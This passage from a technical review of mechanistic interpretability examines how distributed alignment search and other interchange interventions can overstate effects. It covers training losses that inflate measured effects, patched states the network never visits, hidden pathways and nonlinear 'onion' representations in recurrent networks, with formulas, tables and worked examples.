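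This would fit the parasite account well. By layer 20 the model already has the sum, so a separate carry is of little use, but shifting its hidden state can still change the sum. Part of this evidence comes from DAS itself, but Feucht and colleagues also moved states between tasks. When they put the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14, the sum of six and eight.

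Other models may work differently. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers and compared its final-layer hidden states with the "carry potential", which is the total coming from the columns to the right before it is rounded down. A potential of 1.51, for example, means a carry of 1. States with the same column sum lay along a continuous curve, ordered by this potential, and the model's mistakes clustered near the boundaries between digits. A map that looks for a yes-or-no variable along a straight line could easily miss a carry represented as a continuous quantity. But these are observations of ordinary runs, so they show that the hidden states contain this information, not that the model uses it.

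In practice, a variable can be readable from a network's hidden states even when attempts to control it fail. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) read carries from the hidden states of Olmo-3-7B with linear probes but could not control them. Pushing along the probes' directions failed, and copying whole activations never produced the predicted answer. Boundless DAS produced it for 1.6 percent of 64 new pairs in an early version of the model and 12.5 percent in the final one. Dalton does not conclude that the model has no carry. The model may spread the carry over many places or encode it non-linearly, or the interventions may have been in the wrong place or poorly trained. A carry may also be the wrong way to describe how the model adds.

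## Training objectives that inflate the measured effect

Many studies measure how far swapping part of a hidden state moves the output, and treat the part with the largest effect as the best candidate for the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz noticed that swapping a learned part often changes the output more than swapping the whole state, even though the whole contains the part.

### Parts that outdo the whole

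The clearest cases come from a benchmark of English grammar. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, assembled 29 tasks made of sentence pairs that call for different next words. "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". If one is the base and the other the source, a successful swap makes the model continue the base as if it were the source. The score is the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's:

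$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)} - \log\frac{p(y_s)}{p(y_b)}$$

Here *p* is the model's ordinary prediction on the base and *p*\* is its prediction after the swap. A score of 0 means no effect, and each increase of 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten.

Arora and colleagues compared seven ways to choose a single direction in the residual stream, using the same swap along each direction. They used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs per task, took each method's best position in each layer, and averaged over layers. In Pythia-1b, DAS scored 10.74, a linear probe 3.66 and a random direction 0.03. The swap multiplied the odds of the source's answer over the base's by about 46,000 with DAS and about 39 with the probe. Arora and colleagues wrote that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features".

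Their appendix also lists whole-state patching, which copies the source run's entire state at a site without any training. In the smallest model, Pythia-14m, it averaged 1.40 and DAS averaged 3.94, although one might expect copying the whole state to score highest. In one task, the correct next word is "ever" after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" and "never" if the sentence begins with "The". Here, copying the whole state multiplied the odds by about 1.1, and the DAS direction multiplied them by about 245. The model gets only 38 percent of the task right, so it is hard to believe that DAS had found a strong mechanism for it. Across the nine published model sizes, the median ratio of DAS to whole-state patching was between 2.1 and 3.1.

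In the other example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used DAS to train a direction on short film reviews that the model had to complete with a word like "great" or "terrible". A score of 100 percent means that the output moves as far as it would for a review of the opposite sentiment. In Pythia-1.4b, DAS scored 109.8 percent at its best layer, compared with 71.1 percent for a logistic regression probe.

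These DAS scores might be accurate. If the rest of the state contains something that counteracts the variable, intervening on the variable alone should have a larger effect than intervening on the whole state. Alternatively, training may have found a way to influence the output that the network never uses in its own computation.

### The arithmetic of a partial swap

To tell these apart, Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as a reference. The total effect, *T*, is the change in log odds when the source input replaces the whole base input. Patching the whole state at the readout, the last state before the output, has exactly this effect because the input affects the output only through that state. Patching every position of a layer also has this effect, for the same reason.

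For partial swaps, a first-order approximation is enough to explain the puzzle. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let **w** be the gradient of the log odds, which describes how the output responds to a small push in any direction. Copying the whole state adds Δ, so its effect is about **w**·Δ. A swap along a direction **d** of length 1 adds only the part of Δ that lies along **d**, so its effect is

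$$e(\mathbf{d}) = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d}\cdot\Delta)$$

If we split the space into perpendicular directions, these effects add up to **w**·Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the others sum to a negative number.

Suppose the state has two coordinates and the input changes only the first, so Δ = (1, 0). The output responds equally to both coordinates, so **w** = (1, 1).

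| What the swap copies | Change of state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the change, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between Δ and **w** | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to that one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| Direction of **w** | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect possible, but it doesn't isolate the variable better than (1, 0), which is the variable in this example. Its extra effect comes from moving the second coordinate, which the input never changes. The remaining direction has a negative effect only because it moves that coordinate back, not because anything in the network counteracts the variable.

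If the gradient is instead **w** = (0, 1), the output does not depend on the first coordinate. Copying the whole state then has no effect, but copying only the component along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction can arise this way, and so can the gender parasite from the previous section, where copying the whole state would leave the verb unchanged.

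In general, the largest effect relative to the whole depends only on the angle θ between Δ and **w**:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This is 1.207 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 and about 3.4 at 80. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and most of the difference between two inputs is irrelevant to the choice between two particular words. Large angles, and therefore large excesses, should be common.

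With many pairs, a single direction has to work for all of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz average **w**Δᵀ over the pairs and make the result symmetric. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of this matrix are the upper and lower limits on a single direction's average effect, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the effect of the whole state. They prove these first-order results and check the proofs by computer.

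### What the loss rewards

The network and the inputs set this range, and the training objective determines where in it a learned direction ends up. DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which reaches zero only when the model gives the source's answer a probability of 1. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 on the source sentence. Copying the whole readout also gives 0.6. Cross-entropy would still fall if a swap raised this to 0.99, so the objective favours directions that push the probability above what the source run produced.

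Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if it keeps rewarding a larger effect, and target-aimed if it is lowest at a particular effect. The plain logit difference that Tigges and colleagues used is purely effect-seeking. Cross-entropy behaves almost the same way until the source's answer is nearly certain. Probes and differences between class averages are neither, because they are fitted to the hidden states without using the effect of the swap.

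The main experiment covered 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included all of CausalGym, film reviews, indirect object identification and RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about things such as cities and people. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at the readout with four objectives, starting each from the same random directions. One objective was the loss from CDAS, a steering method from *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (2026). This loss compares the patched run's predictions for all possible next words with the source run's.

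| Objective | Loss is lowest when | Effect on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | the source's answer is certain | median 1.64 to 3.00 *T*, depending on the model |
| Mean effect | the log odds move as far as possible | above *T* in all 1,124 cases with room above *T* |
| Squared error | each pair moves by its own total effect | a median of 3.0 percent away from *T* |
| CDAS | all next-word predictions match the source run's | median 0.91 to 1.06 *T*, depending on the model |

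The experiment produced 1,168 usable combinations of a model and a task. In 1,124 of these, at least one direction had an effect reliably above *T*, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded *T* in 1,096 of them. Since only the loss differed between these runs, this is strong evidence that the loss causes the excess.

The exceptions also fit the explanation. In 27 of the remaining 28 cases, the base's answer was "ever", and the models gave that word a median probability of 0.003 to 0.006. Making an improbable word even less probable raises the log odds but barely changes the cross-entropy, so training puts little pressure on that probability to fall further.

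On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change of state was 79.7 degrees, about as expected. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the total effect. The angle measured before training predicted the actual maximum with a median error that ranged from 2.1 to 5.6 percent across thirteen models. Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the maximum relative to *T* grew by a median of 24 to 41 percent per task.

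Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether DAS was isolating the variable from something that opposed it. CausalGym's agreement pairs often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". When they built pairs that changed only the number, DAS still exceeded *T* in all 84 cases. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. The number-only pairs can't separate number from the plural word form itself, but they rule out the most obvious confound, the change of noun.

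Testing on new data did not remove the excess either. Wu and colleagues attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The training objective matters a great deal, but holding out data is not enough to correct for it. On new sentence templates for indirect object identification with two names, DAS exceeded *T* in all thirteen cases. A direction that pushes every input too far will also push new inputs too far. On test sets built quite differently from the training set, the excess often disappeared, mostly because the direction no longer had room to exceed *T*.

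### Sites the network has finished with

A single position in an earlier layer usually carries only part of the total effect, so the reference there is the effect of patching the whole state at that site. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with cross-entropy against this reference at 18,221 sites in six small models, where each site was one region of a sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 *T*.

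Copying one site alone can understate its importance if it works together with another. The researchers therefore also measured how much each site added when they copied it together with one other region of the same layer, and used the larger of the two effects as the reference. DAS's effect still exceeded this reference at 15,998 sites. Between 51 and 64 percent of DAS's combined effect was in excess of the reference, depending on the model and how the effects were summed across sites.

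At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect, even in the best combination. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites off-route. Most effects there were small, with a median of 0.04 *T*, but one in ten was above 0.43 *T*. A researcher who used DAS alone to map where a network handles a variable would wrongly include many of these sites.

Much of the excess comes from attention. In one example, the input to Qwen2.5-0.5B is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the intervention is on the verb "cherished" at layer 10. Copying in the whole state from a negative review moves the answer by only 0.09 *T*, probably because the model has already passed most of the sentiment on to later words. Swapping along the DAS direction moves it by 0.86 *T*, because this swap can make later attention heads attend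 to the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the DAS effect fell to 0.09 *T*.

Attention weights respond unevenly to changes in a head's scores. If a head gives a position 1 percent of its attention, the score for that position must rise by about 4.6 before the weight reaches one half. The natural difference between two inputs may not affect this score. A learned direction can mix that difference with a direction that does raise the score, as it mixed two coordinates in the small example.

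Across all sites, fixing the attention weights removed 58 percent of the amount by which DAS's effect exceeded that of whole-state patching at the same site. Whole-state patching kept 90 percent of its effect, so the fixed weights had not just disabled the network. At the off-route sites, fixing the attention weights removed 75 percent of the DAS effect.

Changing the loss helps inside the network only if the target is right for the site. When DAS was trained with a squared error whose target was the total effect *T*, its effect exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 *T*. This was hardly better than the 0.11 *T* with cross-entropy, because most single sites produce much less than *T*. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at each site, DAS came close to it. The excess is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it does not show that the resulting direction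 is the right one. In the two-coordinate example, the direction of the change and the direction of **w** both have an effect of exactly 1, but only one of them leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

### The benchmark scores again

These results change how we should interpret the CausalGym ranking. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's released code swaps the token positions of the base and the source, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected this and reran those tasks on five models with up to 410 million parameters. For the difference between class averages, the median effect relative to whole-state patching rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98. The probes reached 0.96–1.00, while DAS stayed at 1.9–3.7.

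The simple methods reproduced the effect of the whole state almost exactly, as the first-order account predicts for the direction of the average change. They ranked far below DAS because they did not exceed that effect. Arora and colleagues themselves suspected that much of DAS's lead came from its access to the model's outputs, because DAS also scored well on control tasks with arbitrary answers.

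The benchmark's account of how a network processes a sentence is better supported. In Pythia-1b, Arora and colleagues traced how the information that a sentence begins with "No" moves to "that", then to the auxiliary verb, and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching shows the same path. But DAS also reports an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 *T* at the word "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06 *T*. Fixing attention removes at least 97 percent of the effect that DAS reports there.

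The published sentiment score of 109.8 percent turned out to be weaker evidence of an excess, and could easily be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues' code trained the direction at the adjective but tested it at every position of a layer, where whole-state patching gives exactly 100 percent. A rerun on Pythia-1.4b gave 114.7 percent, with an uncertainty band from 85.0 to 137.4. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested seven models, and none had a band entirely above 100. Even for Pythia-410m, which scored 198.8 percent, the band began at 91.9.

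### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things with any learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region of the layer, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
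3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention fixed. All of this takes at most five patched runs per test pair and works for a direction found by any method. The following examples are from Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of *T*. The last example uses a different text, in which a doctor mentions a vaccination.

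| Site | DAS | Reference | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 (doctor text) | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

At "sweet", the effect measured with DAS is smaller than that of the whole state. At "cherished", it is more than eight times the reference, and nearly all of it passes through attention. Attention contributes nothing to the excess at the readout, because no attention layers come after the readout, and it contributes little in the doctor example.

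IIA can hide such differences because it only records which answer is most likely. Suppose the log odds of the source's answer are −3 on the base and 3 on the source. Whole-state patching at the readout moves them to 3, while patching a direction with three times the total effect moves them to 15. IIA counts each swap as one success. At the readout, cross-entropy DAS exceeded *T* in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, but its accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching in only 555 of them. In 317, both had perfect accuracy.

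### Limits of the reference

Whole-state patching involves no training, but copying one position still creates a run that mixes two inputs. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at both the adjective and the verb moved the output by about 120 percent of the total effect at layers 14 and 15, which is further than the source run itself moved it. For single sites, "what the network produces" means its output in such a mixed run, which may not match its ordinary behaviour. The reference also misses effects that need three or more regions together.

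The first-order theory leaves out terms that depend on the curvature of the network's response. These terms matter little at most readouts, but Gemma-2 caps its final scores, and some directions at its readout exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks. With the cap removed, none did. Inside the networks, trained directions exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The theory also applies only to orthogonal swaps. A general linear map can amplify the change it makes, so it has no comparable upper limit. The check doesn't depend on the first-order approximation.

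Indirect object identification with twenty names is a different kind of exception. No single direction reached the total effect in any model, because each pair of names has its own direction at the readout. For example, if one pair changes and is read from only the first coordinate, and an equally common pair only the second, swapping the whole state has an effect of 1 on both pairs, but swapping a single direction can average only one half. With 16 or more swapped dimensions, DAS exceeded *T* in this task too, so a modest score from one direction does not rule out inflation in a larger subspace.

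A ratio of 1 does not show that a direction is faithful. Makelov and colleagues' suspect direction would pass the check if the site is all three neurons of their copying network, but fail it if the site is only the first two. The check also can't resolve the earlier dispute over whether to call such effects illusions.

The most serious restriction is that in all of these tasks, the correct result of a swap is the source's own answer, so copying the whole state should be enough. Causal abstraction often involves swaps whose correct result differs from the source's answer. In the swap from ABCC into AABC, for example, the algorithm predicts "true", so a faithful partial swap has to produce "true", but copying the whole layer would carry over the source's "false".

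The same applies to benchmark pairs that require one attribute to change while others stay fixed. In *MIB*, whole-state patching fails completely on the pairs taken from RAVEL. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing new alignment maps, including the non-linear ones that Arad and colleagues reported as substantial improvements, with whole-state patching before crediting them with better localisation. But on pairs that differ in several variables, a map could beat whole-state patching because it isolated the right variable, because its objective inflated the effect, or both.

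## Swaps that produce states the network never visits

A swap gives the network a hidden state that is part base and part source, and there may be no input that produces this mixture. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations, (1, 1) on the base input and (3, 3) on the source input. Swapping only the second neuron gives (1, 3), which never occurs in an ordinary run. The later layers still compute an output from this state, but we may learn little from it about how they treat real inputs.

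Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe a layer where this is misleading. It has four neurons, and the network's decision depends on the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

The first two neurons are always equal, so they cancel and the other two determine y. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Replacing only the base's second value with the source's gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives y = −1. The output now matches the source's, although the two neurons that normally determine it still hold the base's values. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models.

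Changing the coordinates sometimes helps. Rotating the axes for the two equal neurons by 45 degrees gives one coordinate for their sum and another for their difference, which is always zero. Swapping either coordinate keeps the neurons equal. But Grant and colleagues prove that a set of states contains the result of every coordinate swap only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. If the set is also convex, it must be a box with its sides along the axes. A disc of radius r around the origin doesn't meet this condition under any rotation of the axes, because a swap between (r, 0) and (0, r) can give (r, r), which is outside the disc. DAS swaps one fixed block of coordinates, so only that block has to vary independently of the rest.

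### How far swapped states stray

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to compare changed states with natural ones. This is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one cloud of points into another. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of natural states.

Grant and colleagues tried three interventions on language models: adding the difference between two average states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and Boundless DAS. All three moved states further from the natural ones than the baseline. They add that this alone does not make any finding from these methods wrong.

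*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports much less divergence for states in Gemma 3 edited by steering, patching and adding noise. The edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. But most pairs of natural states in that model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997. When all states point in nearly the same direction, an unnatural change in a few dimensions would hardly affect these measures.

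The size of an edit is also a poor indicator of whether a swap has produced a state the network never visits. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an orthogonal swap never moves the base state further than its distance from the source state, but it can still activate a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether a divergence matters depends on what the later layers do with it. Let ψ be the part of the network that follows the swap, and let X be a set of states. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null space as

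$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for every } x \text{ in } X\,\}$$

Adding such a *v* does not change the output, so they call this divergence harmless for claims about ψ as a whole. It could still mislead someone who studies a single step inside ψ. They also consider divergence harmless when the network uses only the sign of a coordinate. Replacing a 2 with a 5 may then create an unnatural combination, but both values have the same effect on the network.

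Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. This is a neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on the natural states for a given context but affects the output after an intervention. Their example has four inputs and three units:

$$u_1=\max(0,\,0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$
$$u_2=\max(0,\,h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The network outputs class A if the units' values add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. The intervention adds the difference between the two classes' average states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

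| State | Values | Units | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| First B state, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| Second B state, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

Both changes produce the intended class. But the first one works only through the third unit, which is zero on every natural state.

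Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a changed state onto the nearest weighted average of natural class-A states. Here that gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the network chooses B. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. However, an average of natural states can itself be a state the network never visits. The projected point is the exact average of the two natural A states, and the network does not classify it as A. The other changed state projects to the same point, so the projection also removes a success that came from a unit that class A normally uses.

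A hidden pathway can also have an effect that the experimenter's test inputs don't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number that the context supplies. In an ordinary run, the circuit produces C only if this number exceeds 1.25. After the experimenter changes the first B state, 0.75 is enough. Tests that only use numbers below 0.75 would show the expected A every time.

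### A loss that keeps swaps near natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss. It uses a counterfactual latent vector, which is the average of natural states whose variables have the values that the swap should produce. In the swap from ABCC into AABC, for example, both equalities should end up false, so the target could come from inputs such as ABCD. With **h**′ as the swapped state and **c** as this target, the loss is

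$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}+\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12\|\mathbf{h}'-\mathbf{c}\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{c})\right)$$

The weight ε sets how strongly training pulls the swapped state towards its target. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Few inputs in the existing data had the exact variable values needed, so the researchers had to generate a new input for each swap.

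They also tested a version that applies the new term only to the coordinates assigned to variables and drops the usual DAS loss. The hidden states were artificial, with two meaningful features, ten classes and 16 dimensions of noise, and a small network learned to classify them. Ordinary DAS reached an IIA of 0.997 with a divergence of 0.032 along the two features. The new loss reached an IIA of 0.9988 with a divergence of 0.007, although it doesn't use the network's output.

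The new loss also did better when maps trained on widely spaced classes were tested on closely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 maps, divergence in training accounted for 73 percent of the variation in IIA on the other set of classes. But those maps came from three losses, so other differences between the losses may explain part of this relationship.

*MANCE* (2026), a method for erasing concepts from hidden states, is based on a similar hypothesis, that among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that keep the hidden states natural should damage other concepts less.

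### Matching the source run's predictions

CDAS constrains the output instead of the hidden state. Bao and colleagues, who developed it for steering, argue that training to maximise an answer's probability encourages overfitting. They keep the swap used in DAS but minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched run's next-word probabilities *p*\* and the source run's *p*ₛ:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p^*,p_s)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p^*+p_s)$$

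KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and JS divergence is zero only when the two runs give every word the same probability. If the source run gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "were" 0.3, CDAS penalises a swap that pushes "are" towards 1, because the probability of "were" then falls towards 0.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, this removed most of the inflation at the readout in the typical case, but individual results still ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times the total effect. They show that CDAS reproduces the total effect exactly if one direction can reproduce the source run, but differences between pairs can lead it to learn a different direction.

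CDAS helped less inside the network. Whole-state patching had no reliable positive effect at 4,630 sites, but directions trained with CDAS still moved the output at 3,720 of them, and directions trained with cross-entropy did so at 4,300. The training target is the source run's final prediction, even at a site that contributes nothing to that prediction, so a swap that produces it through a hidden pathway satisfies the loss.

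Matching the source run is also the wrong goal when the algorithm predicts a different answer from the one the source run gives, as with ABCC and AABC. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, offer a more flexible version in which the researcher specifies the possible answers and a rule for transferring them, and the model supplies the probabilities. If the source question's correct option is fourth, the swap should make the base run choose its own fourth option, whatever its label. On *MIB*, this method performed about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. But the loss still depends only on the output that a swap produces.

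### Whether distance identifies the wrong mechanism

Makelov and colleagues' copying network shows why closeness to natural states may be a poor guide. Its natural states are (x, 0, x). With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, we can compare the neuron that the network uses with the suspect direction:

| Swap | New state | Distance to nearest natural state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 2.83 | 5 |
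| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 2.45 | 5 |

Neither state occurs naturally, and the one produced by swapping along the suspect direction is closer to the natural states. Checking for newly active neurons does distinguish the two swaps, because only the swap along the suspect direction activates the second neuron. That check depends on treating individual neurons as the right units, which was part of the earlier dispute.

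In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested distance measures on four language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, in which they had planted hidden pathways. In each experiment, they added 24 units to a later layer, each with a threshold just above the highest value that its input reached on any benchmark prompt. The units stayed inactive in ordinary runs, so the models' answers did not change. If a swap gave the intended answer only with these units switched on, Liu and Chen knew that it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

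Liu and Chen then measured how often a wrong-mechanism success lay further from the natural states than a genuine success, which would be 0.50 by chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer. On subject–verb agreement, neither measure scored above 0.62. They suggest that a small step is enough to trigger a planted unit, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one. Their design makes this result more likely because it places the planted units' thresholds just outside the natural range. Hidden pathways that arise in training may lie further away.

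Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later MLP neuron to the range it covers in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

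DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, pathways that pushed neurons out of range or added new ones supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of its successes. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 percent. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the model's genuine direction, the penalty failed, and at least 92 percent of the remaining successes on the pronoun task still came from such pathways.

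In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, which is some evidence that divergence, though common, is not always pernicious. But the check covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss effects that run through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that attention carried most of the effects at sites the network does not appear to use.

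### False variables on natural states

In the XOR example, a false map can match the algorithm without producing any unvisited states. Suppose the map rewrites the four natural states as (v, x₁), which identifies each input as well as the longer code did. With 10 as the base and 11 as the source, the swap gives (0, 1), the code for input 11. The inverse map returns the natural state for 11, and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also ends on a natural state with the predicted output, although the network never computes XOR. A closeness constraint therefore does not exclude this map. It seems well suited to blocking the construction in the proof that any algorithm fits any network, because that construction sends mixed codes to unvisited states.

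This map has to be non-linear, but a linear map can also produce a false variable on natural states. In Sutter and colleagues' grammar example, the man's state was (−1, −0.5) and the woman's was (1, −0.5). A linear map can measure gender but change the state along both axes, which moves the man's state to (1, 0.5). That could easily be the model's ordinary state for "The women next to the counter", so checking the distance to the nearest natural state would not detect the problem. Grant and colleagues' loss might detect it, because its target would be the average state for feminine subjects. If the training sentences contain only singular subjects, that average state produces "is", while the false rule requires "are".

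A closeness constraint can also reject a true variable. Suppose a network carries the one when it adds 17 and 25. The most direct test of this is to keep the digits 7 and 5 and set the carry to 0, but no input has that combination. The constraint would therefore rule out the test at a layer that still holds both digits.

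## Limiting which maps may count

If any invertible function is allowed as an alignment map, every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. Researchers have to exclude some maps to get a test that can fail, and they disagree about what justifies excluding a map. The oldest proposal is to allow only linear maps.

### Only linear maps

The main argument for linear maps is that they can compute very little themselves. At the last layer of the equality network, for example, they could not make the comparison that a RevNet made. Using them also means assuming that a network stores variables where its later layers can easily read them, and neuroscientists assume much the same when they fit brain recordings to a model by linear regression. Geiger and colleagues note in their philosophical paper on computational explanation that some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear maps too permissive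 and others too restrictive.

If only linear maps are allowed, they will miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an example in gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden state as it goes. Their networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of every size tested got at least 95 percent of the sequences exactly right.

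Csordás and colleagues used DAS to look for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Both searches worked in the large networks but failed in the smallest. They then looked at the small networks' gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state. The gates closed gradually over the sequence, so the networks stored each symbol at a smaller scale than the one before.

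A rough analogue is the number 3.7, which stores a 3 and then a 7. Anyone can recover the 7 by dropping the whole part, but that step isn't linear, and a swap along the only available direction replaces both digits at once. To turn just the second digit into a 2, one has to add a tenth of the difference between 2 and 7, which gives 3.2. Csordás and colleagues edited the hidden states in much the same way. They learned a vector for each symbol, took the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, and scaled it by a learned factor for that position. They call the layered code an onion representation. The table gives the share of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence:

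| Neurons | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair of neighbours | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Someone who allowed only linear maps would have concluded that the smallest networks don't store the symbols separately, although these networks repeat the symbols almost perfectly. DAS succeeded on small networks that copied sequences without receiving their own earlier outputs as input, so small size doesn't explain the failure.

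The onion edit is not quite comparable with a swap, because the experimenter specifies which symbol is present and which should replace it, whereas an alignment map has to get both from the hidden states. The edit also scores 0.94 in the largest networks, where separate subspaces score 1.00, so its success does not show that a network lacks a linear code. The evidence for that is the failure of DAS, which occurs only in networks far smaller than any language model.

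### Curves inside language models

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its hidden states for each answer. The seven averages form a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. The output probabilities also form a loop, because after the correct day, the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days just before and after it.

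They then moved the hidden state from one day to another, either in a straight line or along the fitted loop. The answer passed through the days in order along the loop, but on the straight line it jumped from one day to a distant one. Near the middle of the line, an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day. This is unsurprising because, if the days sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between Tuesday and Friday is only 0.22 from the centre and not close to any day.

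To measure how unnatural a path was, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated how far its outputs strayed from the curve of the model's ordinary outputs:

| Concept | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

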